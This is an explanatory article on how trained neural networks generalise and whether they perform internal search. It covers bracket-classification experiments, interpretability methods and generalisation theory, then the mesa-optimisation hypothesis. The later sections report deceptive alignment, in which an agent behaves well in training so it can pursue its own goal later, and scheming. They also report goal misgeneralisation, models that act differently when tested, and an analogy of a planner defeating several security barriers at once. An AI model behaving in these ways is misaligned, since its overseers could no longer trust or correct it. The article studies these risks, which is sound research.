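# Explaining how trained neural networks generalise and whether they perform optimisation

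## What there is to explain in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an input such as a sentence or a chess position, it computes an output such as the next word or a move. Engineers choose the general form of the function, collect examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. This produces a network that works, often very well, but no description of how it works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers only have to design the training process, and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to supply the missing description by analysing the internal workings of trained networks.

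A network computes in layers. In the simplest networks, each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations depend on the input. Researchers can read any activation and overwrite it in the middle of a computation, which is far more access than a neuroscientist has to a brain.

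Training works on a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the outputs fit the examples. For a network that gives probabilities, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, averaged over examples. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

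$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L(w)$ is the vector of its slopes with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Training repeats this step many thousands of times, each time on a new small batch of examples. The formula does not specify how the network arrives at its outputs.

Developers test a trained network on examples they kept out of training. A network generalises when it performs well on inputs that were not in its training data. The test examples usually come from the same source as the training examples, which makes them in-distribution. Inputs from a different source or pattern are out-of-distribution. A network can be almost perfect on in-distribution inputs and still behave unexpectedly on out-of-distribution ones.

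### Two rules that fit the same brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show how this happens in a small experiment. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to read a string of up to 40 round brackets and answer true or false. The training set held 200,000 strings, half labelled true and half false, and every network went through it five times.

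Two rules fit the training data. In a string of length $n$, let $o(j)$ be the number of opening brackets among the first $j$ symbols and $c(j)$ the number of closing ones. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if $o(n) = c(n)$. Under the nesting rule, the string must also satisfy $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no bracket closes before one has opened. The rules disagree only about strings that meet the first condition but not the second, and Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training set.

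The string `())(()` has three opening and three closing brackets, so it is true under the equal-count rule. It is false under the nesting rule, because a running balance that adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket goes 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0, dropping below zero at the third symbol. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, draw these strings as paths that step up and down. Equal counts bring the path back to its starting height, and nesting also requires that it never goes below that height.

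| String | Running balance | Equal count | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | yes, this kind |
| `(())))` | 1, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | false | false | yes, this kind |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false | never |

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training data. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings of the kind in the last row. Sixty-six networks classified every string as true, as the equal-count rule does. Twenty-eight classified at least 90% as false, as the nesting rule does, though only three of these classified all of them as false. Another 18 used only the first symbol, classifying a string as true if it started with an opening bracket and false otherwise. That heuristic would fail on half of the false strings in training, so these networks must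 also contain a better mechanism that doesn't determine the output on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the heuristic is left over from early training.

Li and colleagues plotted the networks by their answers to individual strings and found that they clustered around the rules. They conclude that a network either follows a rule or does not. This slightly overstates the result, since only 53% of the networks settled stably near either end of the scale, and many of the three-layer networks finished somewhere in between. The two main groups are real, though, and Wang and Murfet found two peaks again when they trained 100 more networks of a single design, with most networks at the equal-count end. They could also shift the split by retraining on altered data.

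Which group a network fell into depended partly on its design and partly on chance. No one-layer network learned nesting, while two-layer networks tended to. Some networks with the same design and training strings, differing only in their random starting weights or in the order of the strings, ended up more than 90 percentage points apart on the held-out strings.

These networks are tiny, with between 53,000 and 153,000 weights, and Li and colleagues knew both candidate rules beforehand because they had built the ambiguity themselves. Nobody has a list of candidate rules for a large language model. One question is which algorithm a network has learned, and another is why training produced that algorithm when others would have fitted the data equally well. A third is whether the learned algorithm performs optimisation, meaning that it searches among possible outputs or plans for one that scores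 high on some objective. Neither bracket rule requires such a search. A network that plays good chess is harder to judge. It might match the position to patterns that usually go with a good move, or it might work through possible continuations and compare them, and we can't tell which from the games it has won.

Alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what people want, depends on how networks generalise and whether they optimise. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, point out that most alignment methods work by shaping the training data, which shapes the learned algorithm only indirectly. If the intended algorithm and an unintended one agree on all the data, both will pass ordinary tests, and the difference will appear when the system meets an input, like `())(()`, on which they disagree. Optimisation makes this more dangerous, because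 a system that searches for ways to reach the wrong goal may find effective ones in situations its makers never considered. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, which further weakens behavioural evidence. They also warn that much of this research rests on a largely untested hope that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer.

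### Attention and circuits

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single brackets in the experiment above. Each position in the sequence has its own list of activations, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. Attention moves information between positions. A small sub-network called an MLP then transforms each position separately. Both steps add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, as Barez and colleagues do, the activations after layer $\ell$ are

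$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

This running total is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it.

Attention consists of several heads that work side by side. From the activations at each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update position $t$, it compares the query at $t$ with the key at every position $t'$ that it may draw on (in a language model, $t$ itself and the earlier ones):

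$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query, and the softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another set of weights, and adds it to the vector at position $t$. Training determines the weights that produce the queries, keys and values, and so determines what information each head moves and where.

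A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) studied in language models. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later contains "Ada" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Lovelace" records that "Ada" came before. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer produces a query that matches this information, so it attends to "Lovelace" and copies that token forward as the likely continuation. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the position of "Lovelace" and the second "Ada" share no information until the earlier head has acted.

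The circuit works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues identify the later head, the induction head, by giving a network a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current one the first time, and it must make that token more probable. A stored table of common phrases would not help, because the tokens are random.

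They also proposed, much more boldly, that circuits of this sort account for most in-context learning, the improvement a model shows from examples in its input with no change to its weights. In small networks made only of attention layers, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the claim now looks too strong. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt's 2025 argument that heads of another type also matter. Partial accounts are normal in this field. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

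### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers often test whether a network's activations contain some piece of information by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the information from the activations. For example, a probe might recover the running balance from the activations of a bracket network. This would show that the activations contain the balance, but not that the network uses it. A network that follows the equal-count rule might well compute the balance on its way to the final total.

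A powerful enough probe may also compute the property itself rather than read it from the network. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. These problems need not matter if the goal is only detection. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues used a simple linear detector on a language model with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour. The detector separated the inputs that triggered the behaviour from the others almost perfectly, but it did not show how the model produced the behaviour.

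Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a component. The researcher sets the component's activations to zero, or to their average, and checks how the network's behaviour changes. If the behaviour fails, the component probably mattered, though the damage may arise because zero is a value that the rest of the network never met in training. If the behaviour survives, the component may still matter, because some networks have backup heads that take over when the usual ones are missing. The result can also depend on the test strings. When Li and colleagues forced every head in their bracket networks to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average, but accuracy on held-out strings changed substantially, falling in some networks and rising in others. Tests on the familiar strings alone would have suggested that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

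Activation patching replaces activations with ones from another run of the same network, which makes it more precise. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence while overwriting one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for each component maps which components carry that information. Both sentences are in English and ask for a location, so components that deal only with those facts will not show up.

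Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong answer tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but spoiling one changes nothing because the other still works. If the job needs both heads, spoiling either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not repair it. A researcher who copies in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit.

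Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input and measuring the effect can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Every patching result holds only for the kind of input the researcher tried. For example, patching a bracket network on strings like those in its training data could locate the components behind its correct answers without showing what those components do with `())(()`.

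## From 2016: the statistical puzzle of generalisation

Statisticians had long had an explanation of why a fitted model works on new data. If there are only a few candidate models, a bad one is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, so a good fit is evidence of a good model. But with enough candidates, one of them will fit any data, so a good fit no longer shows that the model is good. Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, so this explanation was already doubtful for them, and a 2016 experiment showed how badly it fails.

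### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as ships and frogs. They replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images with random ones, so that there was no pattern linking images to labels, and trained ordinary image networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives the results for networks trained without any of the usual aids to generalisation. With the true labels, all three networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

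| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks had memorised the random labels and did no better than chance (10%) on new images. Memorising took only slightly longer than ordinary training. Networks could also fit images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, with over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

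A bound based on the number of weights limits the gap between training error and true error by the same amount whatever the labels are. For the small Inception network, the gap was about 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true ones. A valid bound of this kind must be at least 90 points, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 with true labels. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, has the same problem. It measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and a class that fits them perfectly gets the maximum score, which gives no useful bound. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth of the number in any network in the table.

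Regularisers, such as a penalty on large weights or random cropping of the images, explain only part of why networks trained on real labels generalise. Zhang and colleagues found that they raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, removing them lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still far above the 0.1% expected by chance. A limit on the functions that gradient descent can reach does not explain generalisation either. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that those functions evidently include ones that fit random labels. The paper adds that none of this refutes the classical theorems. They guarantee a small gap between training and test error when the class of models is small, but a model from a large class may still do well without that guarantee.

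### Double descent

Classical theory also suggests that a model has a best size. A model that is too small misses the pattern and one that is too large fits the noise, so test error should fall and then rise as the model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that if the model keeps growing, test error falls a second time. They trained a simple model on 10,000 handwritten digits. The model adds up $N$ randomly chosen features, and only their coefficients are trained. Test error followed the expected curve until $N$ reached 10,000, when the model had just enough coefficients to fit every training example. Its classifications were useless at this point, which is called the interpolation threshold. With more features, the error dropped again, to below its earlier minimum. They also found similar curves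 for a two-layer neural network and for random forests, which are not neural networks.

At the threshold there is essentially one way to fit the data, and fitting the noise requires extreme coefficients. Beyond it, infinitely many choices of coefficients fit perfectly, and Belkin and colleagues took the one with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This gives a smoother function, and adding features allows an even smoother one. When they fitted ten points on a line, the norm (adjusted for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000. In a linear model, gradient descent reaches the smallest-norm solution automatically if the weights start at zero. Every step adds a multiple of some training example to the weights, so they never gain a component that would increase the norm without changing the fit to the examples.

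Small norm only partly explains generalisation, as Zhang and colleagues had already noticed. When they preprocessed handwritten digits with a wavelet filter, the norm of the solution rose from 220 to 390 while the test error halved. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also cautions that double descent doesn't imply that larger models always generalise better. Theorists have worked out the double descent curve for linear regression, random features and related models, but according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), there is still no complete account.

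### Lazy and rich training

In most of these solvable models the features are fixed beforehand, and training only decides how to weight them. A neural network can also change its features. Whether it does so depends on how it is set up, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe two regimes. In lazy training the weights $\theta$ stay so close to their starting values $\theta_0$ that the network behaves like its linear approximation there:

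$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0)$$

When the weights stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ acts as a fixed list of features, and training only finds coefficients for them. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

Changing the scale of the output is enough to switch between the two. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 neurons is trained to match one with only three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the 200 neurons had to change a lot to have any effect, and they grew and clustered around the directions of the three. When they multiplied it by 30, tiny adjustments were enough to reduce the loss, so the neurons hardly moved.

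Lazy training is much easier to analyse. Theorists can predict a lazy network's test error quite accurately, including double descent, though the same theory often overestimates how much data a real network needs. This theory is the best developed, but it is of limited use for explaining learned algorithms such as induction circuits, because it covers the regime in which networks learn the least internal structure.

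### Flat minima

Another explanation, which goes back to a 1997 paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, is based on the shape of the loss around the trained weights. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. The weights can therefore be written with fewer digits, so the solution is simple in the sense that its description is short. Many researchers have reported that flatter minima generalise better.

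Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised a serious objection to explaining generalisation by flatness. In a network that replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying one layer's weights by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged. The smallest case is $f(x) = w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$, with a single training example whose input and correct output are both 1. Around the solution, the squared error is $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function, but the curvature of the loss along $w_2$ is $2w_1^2$, which is 2 in the first case and 20,000 in the second. Defining flatness by the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help, because Dinh and colleagues proved that for such networks this volume is infinite at every minimum.

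So a sharp minimum need not generalise badly, and *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat solutions generalise perfectly. The correlation between flatness and generalisation may still be real for the solutions that training normally finds, since layers are not rescaled by a factor of 100 in practice. In theory, such rescaling does not change the local learning coefficient, a later measure of the loss's shape. Simon and colleagues still list as an open question why steering training towards flatter regions sometimes improves generalisation.

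### Short descriptions

One can also put the length of the description straight into a bound. Before seeing any data, assign every possible function $h$ a share $P(h)$, with the shares adding up to at most one. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ training examples, every $h$ satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

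To prove this, consider a single function $h$ chosen in advance. The probability that its training error is below its true error by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $P(h)\,\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root above. Summing $P(h)\,\delta$ over all functions shows that the probability that the bound fails for at least one of them is at most $\delta$.

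Now give a function that takes $C$ bits to describe the share $2^{-C}$, so that $\ln(1/P(h)) = C \ln 2$. Suppose someone can compress a trained network to 8,000 bits, with $n = 50{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Then $8{,}000 \times \ln 2 \approx 5{,}545$ and $\ln 20 \approx 3$, and the gap is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}548}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.24$$

If the network makes no training errors, we can be 95% confident that it gets at most 24% of new images wrong, however many weights it had before compression. Without compression, the small Inception network takes about 53 million bits at 32 bits per weight, and the bound on the gap is 1,900%, which is useless.

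The bound also distinguishes true labels from random ones. Almost every random assignment of ten classes to 50,000 images takes about 166,000 bits to write down, and the description of a network that reproduces it can't be any shorter, given the images. The bound on the gap between training and test error is then about 1.07. Since that gap can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees nothing, which is the right result because random labels can't be predicted on new images.

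Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds on bounds like this to argue that generalisation never needed rethinking. He reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression to prove, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. To generalise well, he recommends combining a very flexible model with a mild preference for simple solutions, and he illustrates this with a polynomial. It includes powers of $x$ up to 150, with higher powers penalised more. The polynomial fits a simple trend with its low powers, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson attributes double descent to the same preference, because larger networks often compress to smaller files after training. He considers the reason for this an open question.

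Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this kind of simplicity is a property of a single function, and that its value depends on the language used to describe the function. A function with a short description in one code has a long description in another. The bound holds for any code fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions in that code, which is an assumption about the data. Wilson more or less accepts this assumption, since he argues that real-world data and neural networks both lean towards short descriptions. They therefore disagree mostly about whether this counts as an explanation. The theorem shows that a network which fits its data and compresses well will generalise, but it does not explain why training finds such a network.

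### Is gradient descent responsible?

The preference for simple functions might come from gradient descent, or it might already be present in the way weights determine functions. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tried to tell these two explanations apart. They trained a network with two hidden layers to distinguish odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 training images, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. They identified the function each trained network had learned by its answers on 100 test images, which allows about $10^{30}$ possible functions. Then they estimated how often each function would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the draws that fitted all the training data.

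The two methods agreed closely. In both, the same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability. Average test error was 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues conclude that most of the preference exists before training starts, because simple functions that generalise well correspond to far more settings of the weights than other functions do. Wilson cites a more direct test by Chiang and colleagues, who guessed weights until the loss was low and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones.

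This is good evidence that gradient descent has no special ability to find solutions that generalise, at least on small tasks. But Mingard and colleagues could not sample a network's weights directly, so they used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, whose behaviour resembles lazy training. They also defined "functions" very coarsely, counting two networks as the same if they agree on 100 test images, even if they differ on other images.

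### Where the statistical answer stops

The bracket networks from the previous section show why that matters. Suppose the equal-count rule and the nesting rule each take 1,000 bits to write down. With 200,000 training strings and no training errors, the bound guarantees that either rule will misclassify at most about 4% of new strings. The guarantee assumes new strings come from the same source as the training strings, so it doesn't cover strings such as `())(()`, which are the only kind that would show which rule a network has learned.

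A general preference for simplicity does not fully explain generalisation either. The length of a rule in a fixed programming language is the same for every network, yet in Li and colleagues' experiment only networks with more than one layer learned nesting. What training favours must therefore depend on the network's design as well as on the rule. Simon and colleagues note that researchers have described the preference precisely only in very specific settings. They leave open whether deep networks minimise any single measure of complexity and, if so, whether it is program length, circuit size, the norm of the weights or something nobody has yet proposed.

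## 2019: the hypothesis that training produces optimisers

If training favours functions with short descriptions, it might favour one that amounts to "generate the possibilities and pick the best". Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that training may sometimes produce networks that work this way, even if nobody intended it. Gradient descent searches for good weights, and the resulting network would then run its own search, possibly with a different objective. The paper reported no experiments, but it introduced most of the vocabulary for discussing whether trained networks perform optimisation, and gave reasons for and against expecting them to.

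### Optimisers and their objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A system that produces good results without such a search doesn't qualify. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching. An image classifier usually isn't an optimiser either, because gradient descent has adjusted it to make few errors and it need not compare alternatives itself. A route planner that generates several routes, estimates the length of each and returns the shortest is an optimiser.

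The training procedure is the base optimiser, and it selects a network according to the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser (they use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective of its own search is the mesa-objective. "Mesa-optimiser" refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it. The behavioural objective is the one an observer would infer from behaviour alone. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, so having one isn't evidence that a system performs a search.

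Most of the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. An agent whose objective is to reach anything red will do as well in training as one whose objective is to reach doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may competently go to a red object instead of a door. A mesa-optimiser like this is pseudo-aligned, meaning that its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not on all other inputs. Inner alignment is the problem of making the two objectives match. Outer alignment is the problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the programmers want. The programmers in this example solved it, because they wanted the agent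 to reach doors and rewarded exactly that.

The reason training can miss the difference is clearest if we assume that the mesa-optimiser always finds the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, for its own objective:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Training picks the weights $\theta$ by scoring the policy $\pi_\theta$. The mesa-objective affects the score only through that policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same actions in training get the same score. The equal-count and nesting rules for brackets were indistinguishable for the same reason.

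Hubinger and colleagues expect many mesa-objectives to be proxies, partly because a proxy can take less computation. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a direct dislike of pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. They offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

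### Why training might favour search, and why it might not

Their main argument is that search generalises well across varied situations. Fixed heuristics must suit every situation that the network will meet, whereas a search can work out an answer for the situation at hand. In their toy model, an environment contains $N$ situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can supply $P$ bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. It costs $f(x)$ of these bits to build a network that does $x$ bits of search whenever it runs, and training divides the rest equally among the situations. Each situation therefore gets

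$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits in total. For example, let $P = 10{,}000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that the best choice is $x = N/2$. With two situations, this means one bit of search, which raises the total from 5,000 to 5,000.5 and is hardly worth having. With 100 situations, it means 50 bits of search, which raise the total from 100 to 125. The model assumes that no heuristic helps in more than one situation. That is rarely true, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that many of its assumptions are questionable.

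They also argue that search is a compact way to represent a complex policy. A list of every turn in a long maze takes many bits, while a general path-finding algorithm is short and works for all mazes. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, a network trained on a single maze might learn to solve any maze. Third, a network that predicts human behaviour may need to represent how people pursue goals, and could reuse that mechanism for its own search.

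Limits on time and memory make a trained network less likely to use search. A network that must answer after a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of search, and heuristics learned during training are faster. Search also requires storing intermediate results, which is easier in a recurrent network, where activations carry over from one time step to the next. Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search algorithm, because it moves by small improvements and a partly formed search algorithm may not improve performance. Some tasks don't need search, such as noughts and crosses, which can be played perfectly with a few simple rules.

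Ivan Vendrov went further in a 2022 LessWrong post and rejected the compression argument. He argued that search gives the shortest program only if computing time is unlimited, whereas gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, so any steps the network uses for search can't be used for better heuristics. Vendrov counts a process as search to the extent that it evaluates many candidates before returning one. A commenter replied that this describes brute force, and that search is any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Vendrov answered that this definition would include Gauss-Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving linear equations, which computes the solution without considering any alternatives. The disagreement about whether training will produce search is therefore partly about how to define search.

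Researchers could not settle the remaining questions by inspecting the networks of 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems, and thought they would be hard to recognise because researchers understood so little of what happens inside networks.

The possibility that worried them most was deceptive alignment. It requires a mesa-optimiser that has an objective extending beyond the next change to its weights, models the base objective and the fact that training selects for it, and expects this selection to end eventually. Performing well in training may then be the best way to achieve its own objective later. In their example, an agent runs five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. If the agent goes to B at once,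 training replaces its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it can reach B in the three remaining runs. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether models would form goals that extend beyond the period for which training rewards them. Among the arguments against scheming that are based on properties of the trained models themselves, Carlsmith's main one is that schemers must do reasoning that other models don't need.

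### What to look for inside a network

The 2019 definition implies that an optimiser has candidates, an evaluation of them and a step that selects among them. The search must also affect the output, because a network could contain a search whose result it never uses. For a network that finds its way through mazes, the four requirements look like this:

| Part | Evidence for it | What a researcher might mistake for it |
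|---|---|---|
| Candidates | The activations represent several possible routes for the same maze | A representation of only the route that the network takes |
| Evaluation | Each route has a score that changes when the goal moves | A fixed preference, such as for turning right |
| Selection | Raising one route's score makes it displace the others | The last step of almost any agent, which picks the action with the highest output |
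| Causal effect | Overwriting the scores or the chosen route changes the moves accordingly | A route that a probe can read but the network doesn't use |

A probe can help find the candidates, but the last two rows require interventions such as activation patching. The candidates may be moves or routes, or, if a transformer runs gradient descent internally, as some researchers have proposed, successive settings of a small model's parameters. The answer may be a matter of degree, since a network could compare as few as two routes or thousands. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this kind of inspection that a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban is a mesa-optimiser.

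### Agents that competently pursue the wrong goal

The first experiments that this hypothesis inspired looked only at behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, presented at a conference in 2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills on out-of-distribution levels but used them for something other than the intended goal. If the agent had got stuck instead, that would have been a failure of capability.

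Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned instead of "get the coin". When they let it walk through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, a component used in training to estimate future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, which makes it hard to say that the whole system had a single objective.

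They found similar failures in other games:

- An agent that always found cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the idea for this test to Hubinger.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
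- An agent got rewards for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, although it could use only half of them.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which it asks for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before answering. They also studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that chose the wrong order, the agent kept following and did much worse than if it had moved at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it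 was getting.

These experiments established that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal, but they didn't establish that the networks search internally. Langosco and colleagues write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't require a network to represent a goal. A few reactions, such as "jump over obstacles and otherwise go right", could produce everything the CoinRun agent did. The results also don't show how common the problem is, because Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce it.

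It still matters whether such an agent searches. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of its environment and a biased model of reward. A better model of the environment would normally help the agent generalise, but here it would make the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Whether the definition is too narrow

Some critics had already argued that the 2019 definition was too narrow. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), Matthew Barnett objected that it excludes even humans, who were supposed to be the prime example, because people rarely list their options and score them against an explicit objective. The definition also excludes simple networks that go wrong in the way Hubinger and colleagues feared. In the game with keys and chests, which Barnett had proposed, a network could follow the wall until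 it sees a key and then move towards it. It would behave as if it were maximising keys, but it would have no search and no stored objective. A safety method that works by reading the mesa-objective out of a network would therefore fail on such a system.

One of the 2019 paper's co-authors replied that he would happily give up the claim that agents are well described as optimisers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it, however goals are defined. Another commenter defended the focus on search by comparing two prisoners. Carol would walk out through an open door but never plans an escape. Bob behaves exactly as she does, except that he spends an hour a day working on a way out. Five security barriers that each work 90% of the time will hold Carol with 99.999% certainty, but Bob will find a way to make all five fail together.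 So even if very little of a system's behaviour comes from search, that part may be what makes it dangerous.

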